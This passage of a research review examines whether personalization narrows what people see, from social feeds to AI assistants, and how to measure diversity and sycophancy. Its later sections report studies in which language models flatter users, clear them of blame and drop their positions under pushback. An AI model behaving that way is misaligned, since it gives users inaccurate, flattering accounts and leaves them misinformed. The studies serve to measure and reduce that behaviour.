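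Suppose Ines has used X's algorithmic feed for three years and now follows forty accounts she found through it. If a researcher switches her to a chronological feed for three months, she keeps reading those accounts. If her opinions stay the same, the researcher can't tell whether the algorithm never affected them or still affects them through the accounts she follows.

In the Meta experiment, Guess and colleagues showed that three months without the algorithm did not noticeably change existing users' attitudes. The experiment could not show how the algorithm had affected those users earlier. Its result is consistent with the algorithm having had no effect, or with an earlier effect that lasted after the algorithm was removed.

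The explanation is less certain for Facebook than for X, because the platforms differ and nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithmic feed on at Meta. There is some doubt about X too, because the people who had chosen a chronological feed were older and more educated than the others, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they couldn't measure. For example, people who like to control what they see might choose the chronological feed and also react more strongly when they lose it.

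### Persuasion in one direction

Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Democrats saw more of what they disagreed with, whereas a filter bubble would reinforce what each person already thinks, which should make liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

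The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample is too small to be sure. For Republicans, a general push to the right looks the same as reinforcement of existing views. The algorithm also personalized the feed somewhat, promoting political activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. The experiment is strong evidence that a feed can change opinions, but only weak evidence that feeds do so by giving people more of what they already think.

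The absence of an effect on affective polarization doesn't rule out an effect from other feeds. The longest experiment so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months, with a sample of 9,386 people. The alternative rankings, which favoured constructive posts or added news, reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. This effect is very small, and because researchers had designed the feeds to reduce hostility, it doesn't show that ordinary feeds increase affective polarization.

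Surveys of individuals can also miss changes in how groups relate to each other. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently makes political debate less segregated into separate camps. Its estimate concerns the debate as a whole, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked each user how warmly they felt towards the two parties. Both results can be true, because people may mix more without liking each other any better.

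### Learning about invented aliens

The effects of personalization are hard to detect in adults' political opinions because adults have usually held them for years. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) studied people who were learning something entirely new, a set of imaginary crystal-like aliens in eight categories. Grey boxes hid each alien's six features, such as its brightness and the size of a circle, until the learner clicked. Every learner saw 128 aliens before taking a test.

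For some learners, an algorithm chose the aliens. It was a simplified version of a published method for recommending YouTube videos, and it tried to show aliens that would get the most clicks:

1. For each feature, it estimated the chance that the learner would open that box. The estimate was the number of times the learner had opened it plus 1, divided by the number of aliens so far plus 2. It therefore started at 50%, and someone who opened the brightness box for nine of the first ten aliens would get 10/12, or 83%.
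2. It used these estimates to predict how many boxes the learner would open on each of 32 possible aliens.
3. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and drew the next one from among them, favouring those at the top.

One comparison group saw all eight categories equally often and was told to open every box. Another freely chose what to study, without an algorithm.

The learners with the algorithm saw a narrower range of categories and opened fewer boxes. When they later sorted new aliens, their mistakes showed a more distorted understanding of the categories than the first comparison group's. The people who chose freely saw the categories almost evenly and did about as well as the first comparison group. This suggests that the algorithm caused the narrowing, and that people left to explore an unfamiliar subject don't necessarily limit themselves to a small part of it.

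Learners also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that people in the personalized groups were often highly confident when they were wrong, especially about categories they had rarely or never seen. A conference abstract by Bahg, Day and Galdo suggests this could happen if learners assume that what they haven't looked at resembles what they have, because a narrow set of examples would then seem sufficient and raise their confidence. So asking such learners whether they feel well informed would give a misleading answer.

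The evidence has several weak points. The main analysis covered 200 people, about 20 for each combination of group and category system. The clear results came from two category systems. In a third, even the learners who saw everything confused neighbouring categories, and personalization made no clear difference. It also made no clear difference in a separate task where people judged whether two aliens belonged together. The evidence was weaker when Bahg and colleagues counted only correct answers than when they also considered which wrong categories people chose. The effect could be smaller or larger with real topics, because people have feelings about those and can talk to friends who know more about them.

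### What carries over to generated media

The platform experiments all tested software that selects existing media. The study that comes closest to generated media has language models do the selecting. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) took real viewing histories from 97 people and the 30 videos in YouTube's sidebar at each point, and asked three language models to reorder those videos.

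When the instructions mentioned only the viewer's taste, the models matched it better than YouTube had, but the top of their lists covered a narrower range of political positions. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. The third, which tends to decline openly partisan requests, did not. When the researchers added instructions to broaden the political range and rank such videos lower, all three models put fewer of them near the top, and their lists still matched the viewer's taste better than YouTube's.

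Although this study measured what people would see, not what they would think, it makes the bot experiment less reassuring. YouTube's recommender drew partisan viewers towards the centre in 2023, but that result applies to one system at one time. A language model with a different instruction can produce a narrower list from the same videos.

A limited stock of videos can have a moderating effect. Liu and colleagues found that after an extreme video, YouTube recommended slightly more moderate ones on average, as one would expect if few videos are as extreme as the one just watched. A generator would not have this limit, because it could make new videos that are just as extreme.

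A system that generates media for one user would also control what each item says. In the YouTube experiments, what the videos said had a clearer effect than the mix of videos did. This is a reason to expect stronger effects from generated media than from feeds, but none of these experiments tested that, and people may discount a text when they know software wrote it for them.

The asymmetry between switching personalization on and switching it off probably carries over to assistants, since an assistant's memory can work much like a list of followed accounts. If Ines has asked about rent from a tenant's point of view for two years, those conversations have shaped both her assistant's memory and the questions she has learned to ask. A researcher who turned off personalization for a month might find no change in her views and wrongly conclude that it had never affected them. An experiment would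 avoid this problem if it recruited people who had not used the assistant before and gave only some of them a version with memory.

The short duration of the experiments is harder to overcome. They ran from 23 minutes to six months, but people may keep the same assistant for years. Most of the experiments also measured political attitudes, so they have little bearing on Ines's taste in fiction or her quarrel with her sister.

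People often ask an assistant about subjects they know nothing about, and the alien experiment may be the closest match to that use. Someone who has followed local politics for years would probably notice if a summary of the rent-cap vote left out the builders, but a person who moved to the city last month might not know the builders were involved.

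## How to measure whether one person's media is narrowing

Suppose Ines's assistant keeps everything it writes for her, and she lets a researcher read it all to find out whether its range has narrowed. The work has four steps:

1. Choose what ought to vary. It could be topic, source, viewpoint, style or moral outcome (who turns out to be right).
2. Label every item for that feature.
3. Compute a diversity score for each week or month.
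4. Compare the scores with a baseline.

Computing the score is the easy part. If two researchers disagree about Ines, they have probably chosen different labels or different baselines.

### From labels to a score

The simplest score is the number of categories, but it treats a month with 29 mysteries and one western the same as a month with 15 of each. Shannon entropy also takes the shares into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the categories, the entropy in bits is:

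H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy (H) is zero when everything falls into one category and highest when all categories are equally common. Converting it from bits to an effective number of categories, 2^H, makes it easier to picture. This is the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy.

| Ten stories for Ines | Entropy | Effective number of genres |
|---|---|---|
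| 5 mysteries, 3 ghost stories, 2 westerns | 1.49 bits | 2.8 |
| 8 mysteries, 1 ghost story, 1 western | 0.92 bits | 1.9 |

In the first row, the mysteries contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 bits, the ghost stories 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52 and the westerns 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46. The total is 1.49 bits if the parts are added before rounding. A count of genres would be three in both rows, so it would not show the change.

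Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used the effective number to compare how varied the factual claims of 27 language models are. They preferred it to entropy because entropy is logarithmic. Going from 16 equally common genres to 8 lowers entropy from 4 bits to 3, a fall of 25%, while going from 4 to 2 lowers it from 2 bits to 1, a fall of 50%. The effective number halves in both cases. So a one-third fall in entropy doesn't mean that a third of the variety has gone.

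Ten stories are also too few to show narrowing. If an assistant picked genres at random, with fixed chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, about one in eleven batches of ten stories would be at least as narrow as the second row.

Larger samples can also mislead, because they miss more of a varied output than of a monotonous one. Suppose 12 of Ines's 30 stories have a setting that appears only once. The chance that her next story has a new setting is roughly 12 in 30, so the sample covers about 60% of what the assistant tends to write. Wright and colleagues estimated this coverage for each model and reduced the samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

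### Narrower than what?

Take the month with eight mysteries, which has 1.9 effective genres. Whether that is narrow depends on the baseline, as these invented figures show.

| Baseline | Genres in the baseline | Effective number | Verdict on Ines's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reading a year ago | 8, 1 and 1 out of ten | 1.9 | No change |
| What she would choose unaided | 5, 3 and 2 out of ten | 2.8 | About a third narrower |
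| The available supply | Ten genres, equally common | 10 | Less than a fifth of the range |

Ines's past media use is the easiest baseline to obtain, but the assistant may already have shaped it. What she would choose unaided comes closest to the idea of a filter bubble, because it separates the software's effect from her own selective exposure. It is also the hardest to observe, so the YouTube bot experiment used people's real viewing as an imperfect substitute. The supply of available media is a demanding baseline, since nobody consumes media in proportion to what is available, and there's no obvious reason why Ines should.

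News researchers have tied their baselines to ideas about what news is for. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) derives five measures from theories of democracy and distinguishes the pool of available articles, the recommended set and the user's reading history. In the version that *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses, "calibration" compares the topics of the recommended articles with those in the user's history. "Representation" compares the recommended articles' frames, or angles, with those in the whole collection, and "alternative voices" compares the same frames with those in the user's history. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and neither end is good or bad in itself.

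A generator has no catalogue to compare a user's media with, so measuring narrowing requires another baseline. One option is to ask the same model the same question without the user's profile. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 open-ended questions, each paired with a history of real conversations in which someone had revealed a related preference. The question concerned a different situation from the preference, so many answers would have been reasonable. Six models answered each question ten times with and without memory, and another model grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user.

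Adding a memory system lowered the entropy of the answers by about 34% on average. With memory, all ten answers meant the same thing for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without it.

The measured narrowing depends on the baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5's entropy was 1.37 bits with no history, 1.03 bits with the whole history in the prompt, and 1.04 bits with a simple system that looks up related past conversations. The lookup system therefore reduced entropy by about a quarter compared with no history, but not compared with the whole history.

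A narrower answer can be better if it leaves out suggestions the user can't use. Suppose Ines, who rents her home, asks how to save money, and 12 of the 20 possible suggestions are useful to renters. If the assistant offers six, five of them useful, it covers 30% of all the suggestions but 42% of the useful ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured both percentages for 50 invented people and 100 requests for advice. They also checked whether useful suggestions went missing more often for people of a particular age, gender or economic status. Measuring against only the useful suggestions is fairer to personalization, but someone has to decide for the user what is useful to her.

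Human work provides an outside standard for judging variety. Wright and colleagues found that every model made less varied claims than a set of 40 web pages from a Google search, although models' claims had become more varied over three years. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. In fiction, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than stories written by people.

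If Ines's stories resemble each other, some of the resemblance may come from the model and would affect every user. Comparing her stories with ones the same model writes without a user profile separates this general sameness from the effect of her profile, whereas comparing them with human-written stories mixes the two.

### One reader's range and the distance between readers

A reader can have a wide range while sharing nothing with her neighbours, and a whole city can read the same narrow selection. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, therefore measure variety within each user and difference between users separately, and define the filter-bubble effect as a ratio:

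filter-bubble effect = variance of the users' averages / average variance within each user

On a genre scale from 0 to 10, Ines might read stories at 1, 2 and 3 while a colleague reads stories at 7, 8 and 9. Their averages, 2 and 8, have a variance of 9, and the variance within each reader is 0.67, so the ratio of the first variance to the second is 13.5. If both switch to stories at 4, 5 and 6, the ratio drops to zero, but each still reads just as narrow a range. Anwar and colleagues call this outcome homogenization. In their simulations, recommenders that relied on past consumption weakened the filter-bubble effect mainly by steering everyone towards the same blockbusters, while each user's own range hardly changed.

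Fragmentation is the usual measure of how much news differs between users. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) computes it from story chains, which are sets of articles about the same event, and averages the difference over all pairs of users. This works for a recommender, but in generated news it would miss differences in how the same event is presented. If Ines and her landlord each get one summary about the rent cap, their fragmentation is zero even if one summary favors the cap and the other opposes it.

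RecLoop, Yang and colleagues' simulation of online shoppers, tracks both kinds of diversity. Its "generative" recommenders only choose existing products, so its results are not direct evidence about stories, but they show how measures of the same system can disagree.

The generative recommenders preserved more of each customer's own range and usually kept different customers' lists more distinct. To compare two customers, Yang and colleagues calculated what share of the products on either list appeared on both. At the end, this overlap for office products averaged 22% and 14% with the two conventional recommenders, and 11% and 6% with the two generative ones.

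A generative recommender identifies each product by a sequence of codes that runs from broad to specific. In one of those systems, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of office-product recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. The last codes in the sequence kept much more of their variety. The system was choosing mostly from a few broad groups of products, but its lists still looked fairly varied because those groups don't match the shop's own categories.

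The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not calibrate the simulated customers against real ones.

### Whether changed behaviour changes the offer

A narrow feed may simply reflect narrow taste. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bubble Escape Potential, a measure that tries to separate the recommender's effect from the user's taste. It compares what a recommender offers people when they try to broaden their range with what it offers the same people when they don't.

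The main test used language models to play 200 film viewers, whose tastes came from real viewing records. Each viewer went through eight rounds twice, once with instructions to explore unfamiliar films and once with instructions to rely on the recommender. For each round, the researchers divided the number of categories offered when viewers explored by the number offered when they relied on the recommender, then averaged the results. A score of 1 means exploring made no difference, and a higher score means viewers could more easily broaden what they were offered by exploring. Recommenders that predicted people's tastes more accurately tended to have lower scores.

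Feng and colleagues tested the common suggestion of mixing in random items by replacing between 10% and 90% of the recommendations with random ones. Small amounts didn't help. Escape potential fell slightly, reached its lowest point at about 30% random items, and returned to its original level only at about 70%.

The score is a ratio, which may explain part of this. If explorers see 12 categories and followers see 8, the score is 1.5. If random items add two categories for everyone, the score drops to 14/10, or 1.4, although everyone now sees more. Using other measures, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) found in *Understanding the Information Cocoon* that a small chance of random picks raised the entropy of one news recommender's lists by 11% on a large dataset but left the number of topics almost unchanged.

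In Feng and colleagues' results, a completely random recommender scored 1.35, although it ignores what users do and should score about 1. This is probably because the explorers also had the highest activity setting, so they looked at more pages and saw more categories. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that when they made simulated users more active, the users began choosing items that didn't match their tastes, just to keep browsing. A cleaner escape test would give both groups the same number of pages.

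*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured narrowing on real video platforms in China. The researchers recorded two people browsing short videos, interviewed each with an AI system, and trained software agents to imitate them. The agents then used new accounts on Bilibili, and the researchers counted the categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, the number of categories had fallen by 20% for one persona and 40% for the other.

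The baseline is a new account, for which a platform has no data. Some narrowing is almost inevitable once personalization begins, so these figures show that the range narrowed but not that it became narrower than either person would have chosen.

Zhao and colleagues measured escape by having each agent watch 400 videos in character and then 400 with its behaviour reversed, staying longest on the kinds of video it used to skip. They also call their score Bubble Escape Potential, but it measures how much the mix of categories changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap.

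| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, TikTok's sister app | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of persona A's videos to about 6%, and music rose. Persona B's feed on Douyin barely changed. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a wider range, since a feed that switched from only comedy to only music would score 1. Some of the change may also be ordinary drift. Running a second account that kept the persona's original behavior could have provided an estimate of that drift.

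### How the measures fail

The most serious failures come from the labels. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) analysed 11,800 stories that an older OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote for 236 countries, 50 for each. Labelled by country, the stories have 236 effective categories, the maximum. But nearly all of them have the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event. If they were labelled by plot, the effective number would be close to one.

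The same thing could happen with opinions. Ines might get ten summaries, two each about rents, buses, schools, parks and policing, and find the council's critics described as wrong in all of them. The effective number of topics would be five, but the effective number of verdicts would be one.

The result also depends on how narrow the categories are. Wang, Huang and Sang simulated clicks on a news recommender over several rounds and measured the share that fell into categories the user had read before. With the same recommender and dataset, the share was 96% using 20 broad categories and 64% using 257 narrower ones.

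Simulated users introduce errors. Feng and colleagues' simulated viewers matched real people's preferences about 70% of the time and rated too generously, giving four or five stars in 78% of their ratings, compared with 58% for real users. In the Chinese study, persona B's agent misjudged viewing times by an average of 19 seconds, when the person it imitated watched for an average of 22 seconds, so the 40% decline comes from a fairly rough imitation of one person. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) suggests giving people and agents the same task and comparing their choices, which would at least expose the worst mismatches.

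One approach is to ask people how narrow their media seems to them. In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) gave 451 Romanian Facebook users a questionnaire called Bubblemetrix before an election. Respondents rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs" from 1 to 5. The questionnaire's four scales cover awareness of the algorithm, perceived diversity of sources, agreement with the user's own views, and repeated engagement.

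In a survey by Opariuc-Dan and colleagues, people who scored higher on source diversity also tended to score higher on having their views confirmed. The researchers suggest that platforms may create an illusion of diversity. That is possible, but people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern. Fewer than 7% of those who opened the survey finished it, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents' impressions may differ from what Facebook showed them. A questionnaire can show whether Ines feels her media is too narrow, but not what her summaries omitted. The people who learned about invented aliens from a narrow sample were often confident when they were wrong.

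### Labels for generated stories and news

Software can score how similar the texts are without any labels, but *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) warns that such scores can miss differences readers would notice. It cites earlier research in which adjusting a model's settings changed the form of its texts without much changing their meaning. Explicit labels take longer to produce but are easier to check. For Ines, a useful set of labels would cover at least the following.

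| What to label | Her story | Her news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A murder in a harbour town | The vote on a rent cap |
| Whose viewpoint leads | The night nurse's | The tenants' |
| Who plays which part | Landlord as murderer, nurse as hero | Council as protector, economist as objector |
| How it unfolds | A crime, then a solution | The benefit first, the objection in the last half-sentence |
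| Who turns out to be right | The nurse | Supporters of the cap |

Measures for fiction can build on existing work. *StoryScope* (2026) uses language models to label human-written and AI-generated stories on 304 features in ten groups. Narrative theory also offers a relevant distinction between who tells a story and whose point of view limits what the reader learns. For example, a landlord could narrate every one of Ines's mysteries while the reader still saw everything from the nurse's point of view.

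News also needs labels for the sources quoted and the frame. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes plain variety from variety that serves democratic aims, such as including different voices. Maximum entropy is the wrong target for some of these labels. If half of Ines's summaries reported that the cap had passed and half that it had failed, they would get a perfect score even though half of them were false. A checklist of key facts is a better test of accuracy.

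The researcher should choose the labels before looking at the data. If ten unrelated labels each carry a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show narrowing when nothing has changed. Two people should label a sample independently, without knowing whose stories they are reading, before software labels the rest.

The best baseline would come from replaying Ines's own requests. The researcher could run each of her requests from one month ten times with her profile and ten times without it, then compare the effective numbers for each label. If the stories generated without the profile have four kinds of culprit and the culprits in those generated with it are mostly landlords, the profile is responsible for the narrowing.

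Replaying cannot detect narrowing in the requests themselves, because it holds them constant. If Ines asks for harbour mysteries more often than she did a year ago, the version without her profile will write more of them too. Her requests therefore need their own labels and diversity score. If they have narrowed, her taste may have changed by itself, or a year of these stories may have changed it. Only a trial with real users could determine which.

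## Checking whether an assistant that knows the user agrees more

Running Ines's requests with and without her profile can also show whether the profile makes her assistant agree with her more. Researchers distinguish two forms of excessive agreement. In agreement sycophancy, an AI system approves of or flatters the user too much, as when a chatbot tells Ines she was right about the quarrel although her own account suggests she wasn't. In perspective sycophancy, the system adopts the user's viewpoint too much when it explains or frames something. For example, it might explain rent caps to Ines the way a tenants' group would, without ever telling her she was right.

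Both definitions depend on the word "excessive". If Ines is right, an assistant that agrees with her is correct, so a count of agreeable replies means little unless the researcher knows when agreement was justified.

### Why an assistant might agree

One possible cause is that developers commonly train models on human raters' choices between pairs of replies. If the raters like agreement, the model learns to agree with everybody. It can do this without a profile of the user, because a question often reveals the user's opinion. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to say yes both to people who ask whether films are getting longer and to people who ask whether they are getting shorter.

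The other possible cause is the profile, which matters most when the question is neutral. If Ines asks "How do rent caps work?", the assistant can infer what she would like to hear only from her profile.

Raters may like agreement less than this account of training assumes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human ratings. In one that Anthropic collected, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The remaining pairs were ties.

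The sets differed most when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of raters may therefore affect how much a model flatters users, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the ratings to test this.

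The researchers trained models with AI judges, which many developers use alongside human raters. They asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on 20 such sets of rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rules. The researchers had picked values that were likely to show an effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results. The experiment shows how AI judges could train a model to flatter users, but it didn't measure how often this happens.

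To separate the effects of training from those of the user's profile, a researcher can ask a fully trained model the same question several times and change only the text before the question.

| What comes before the question | What the replies reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How readily the model agrees with anyone |
| A long, unrelated text | Whether extra text alone changes this |
| Another person's profile | Whether personal details change it, even if they don't fit |
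| The user's own profile | Whether details that fit the user change it further |

The separation is imperfect, because a profile can only influence a model that has learned to use it. But it shows what a product would gain if its developers removed the profile, and what they would still have to fix in training.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison with real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 US colleges used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 requests each. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept one continuous conversation with each student. Seventeen students described themselves as liberal or very liberal, ten as moderate, and eleven as conservative or very conservative.

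To test agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. The researchers rewrote each conflict so that any student could plausibly have asked about it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models then replied under four conditions: no context, unrelated synthetic conversations, a student's actual conversations, and a memory profile (a model's summary of those conversations).

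GPT-4o judged the replies, counting a reply as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its judgments matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
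| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so the memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate had less room to rise, because the model already approved of the user in 73% of replies without any information about them. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can receive a profile without becoming more agreeable, but it still did not suggest any fault in about 40% of replies.

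The profile contained no more information than the conversations it came from, yet in three models it had a much larger effect. It also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results fit this explanation. The increase in agreement was not significantly related to how accurately a model had inferred the student's personality. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. A researcher could test this explanation by supplying the same profile with and without the instruction.

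Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion, once with a student's conversations and once without. The students saw both explanations in random order and rated, from 1 to 4, how closely each reflected their own political views.

Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. The researchers also had each model guess the student's politics and asked the student how accurate the guess was. Explanations matched the student's views more closely when the guess was better, scoring about a quarter to half a point higher when it was very accurate than when the model couldn't infer the student's politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

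We would expect this if the model needs the profile to work out which answer would agree with the user. Any model can infer from "Was I wrong?" which answer the user hopes for, but it can't do so from "Explain one policy on taxes" alone. The evidence is still only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned which students the models would understand. Students who discuss politics with a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways.

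The students gave the two explanations different scores in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but the researchers can't tell how many because they did not ask students to compare two explanations that both lacked context. Companies do not offer their products' memory features to outside programs, so the researchers also had to build their own memory profiles. A commercial assistant could do better or worse.

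### Swapping the profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They used 3,298 messages, each written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person. They labelled every claim in advance, for example as false, disputed or impossible to verify. A reply counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, so agreeing with someone who was right did not count against a model.

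| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, average of 14 models |
|---|---|
| The invented person's profile | +6.97 points |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
| That profile, then long questions and answers on science and maths | +2.42 points |
| Long conversations with a person, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
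| Long questions and answers on science and maths only | −1.45 points |

The comparison with someone else's profile is the most informative. Both profiles are short descriptions of a person, but only the one that fit the user had a clear effect, so neither the length of the text nor the presence of personal details alone can explain it. The effect was strongest when the profile came directly before the message, roughly as happens when a user opens a new chat in a product that loads its memory each time.

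All 14 models agreed more when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from under 1% to 48%. For a buyer who wants an assistant that disagrees when it should, choosing the right model would therefore help more than switching memory off. Models without a profile also gave in more often to people who seemed closed to disagreement (34% of messages) than to people who seemed open to it (14%).

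These increases are much smaller than the largest ones in the student experiment, but the figures are not comparable because the questions, models and definitions of failure differed. Using invented people may also have exaggerated the effect of a matching profile. The researchers wrote each message for one person, so the profile was always relevant, whereas much of what an assistant remembers about Ines has nothing to do with her next question.

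### Adviser or opponent

An assistant can become warmer without giving up its judgement. Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured the two separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models the same requests with and without details about an invented user, such as age, job and personality. GPT-4o mini then compared each pair of replies. If the details made no difference, the personalized reply would score higher on any given quality in 50% of pairs.

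In personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hesitant or deferential in 70%, but more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 27%. Personalized replies were more likely to question the user's premise, often by pointing to the user's own traits. In conflicts where a Reddit forum had blamed the user, adding the user's details made replies warmer but did not change how the models assigned blame.

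In debates, by contrast, when a user told the model "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 73% of pairs. In a check on one model, adding only demographic details had the same effect, but adding neutral text did not. Over ten rounds of objections, details about the user did not by themselves make the model abandon its position more often, but they did when the objections also drew on the user's supposed personal experience.

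Kelley and Riedl's result on blame seems to contradict that of Jain and colleagues, who found that memory profiles made three models much more likely to clear the user. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl added personal details without saying how to use them. The two studies also tested different models, and Kelley and Riedl's invented people may give a model less information than two weeks of a student's life.

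Real debates produced a similar pattern. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people and gave each a topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. Some debated GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes, while others read a fixed statement. For some debaters, the model also had personal details, including their initial opinion and reasons.

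On a five-point scale, the chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points on average, or 1.5 when it had the person's details. The opinions of people who debated it changed only slightly more than those of people who had just read a statement, and the difference was not significant. In most debates the two positions drew closer, usually because the chatbot moved further than the person did. People noticed the gap closing but greatly underestimated by how much. They did not rate the chatbot as more sycophantic when it had their details.

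The difference between 1.2 and 1.5 is small enough to be due to chance. Changing position is also not always a fault, because a debater who hears a good argument should move. Jiang and colleagues measured how far the model moved, but not whether the arguments justified the change.

### Tailoring the explanation or the conclusion

An assistant that knows Ines is a nurse can use medical terms without explaining them, and one that knows she is tired can be brief. An assistant can adjust an answer's reading level, length and examples without changing its claims. Suppose Ines and a landlord each ask what a rent cap would do, and the best evidence shows that it would slow rent increases for existing tenants and somewhat reduce new building.

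| | Reply to Ines | Reply to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored explanation | Your rent would rise more slowly. Developers would probably build somewhat fewer flats, which would matter if you had to move. | You couldn't raise your tenants' rent as fast. Developers would probably build somewhat fewer flats, so yours would face less competition. |
| Tailored conclusion | The cap would protect tenants, and fears about building are exaggerated. | The cap would backfire, because developers would stop building. |

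Both people learn about the same two effects when the assistant tailors its explanations, but when it tailors its conclusions, each hears what they hoped to hear and they end up with incompatible beliefs about the same policy.

Some conclusions should depend on the user. If Ines asks whether to sign a three-year lease, the right answer depends on her savings and on whether she expects to move. A useful check therefore changes the opinions in her profile but not the circumstances. If the assistant recommends the lease to an Ines who supports rent control but not to an otherwise identical Ines who opposes it, her politics have affected advice that should depend on her circumstances. The comparison needs the same blind labelling and repeated runs as the test for narrowing.

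Tone is harder to classify. Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take steady warmth and hedging as agreement, even if a careful reading shows that the assistant never agreed. Checking only the wording would miss this, so testers should also ask users what they think the assistant concluded.

### What agreement does to people

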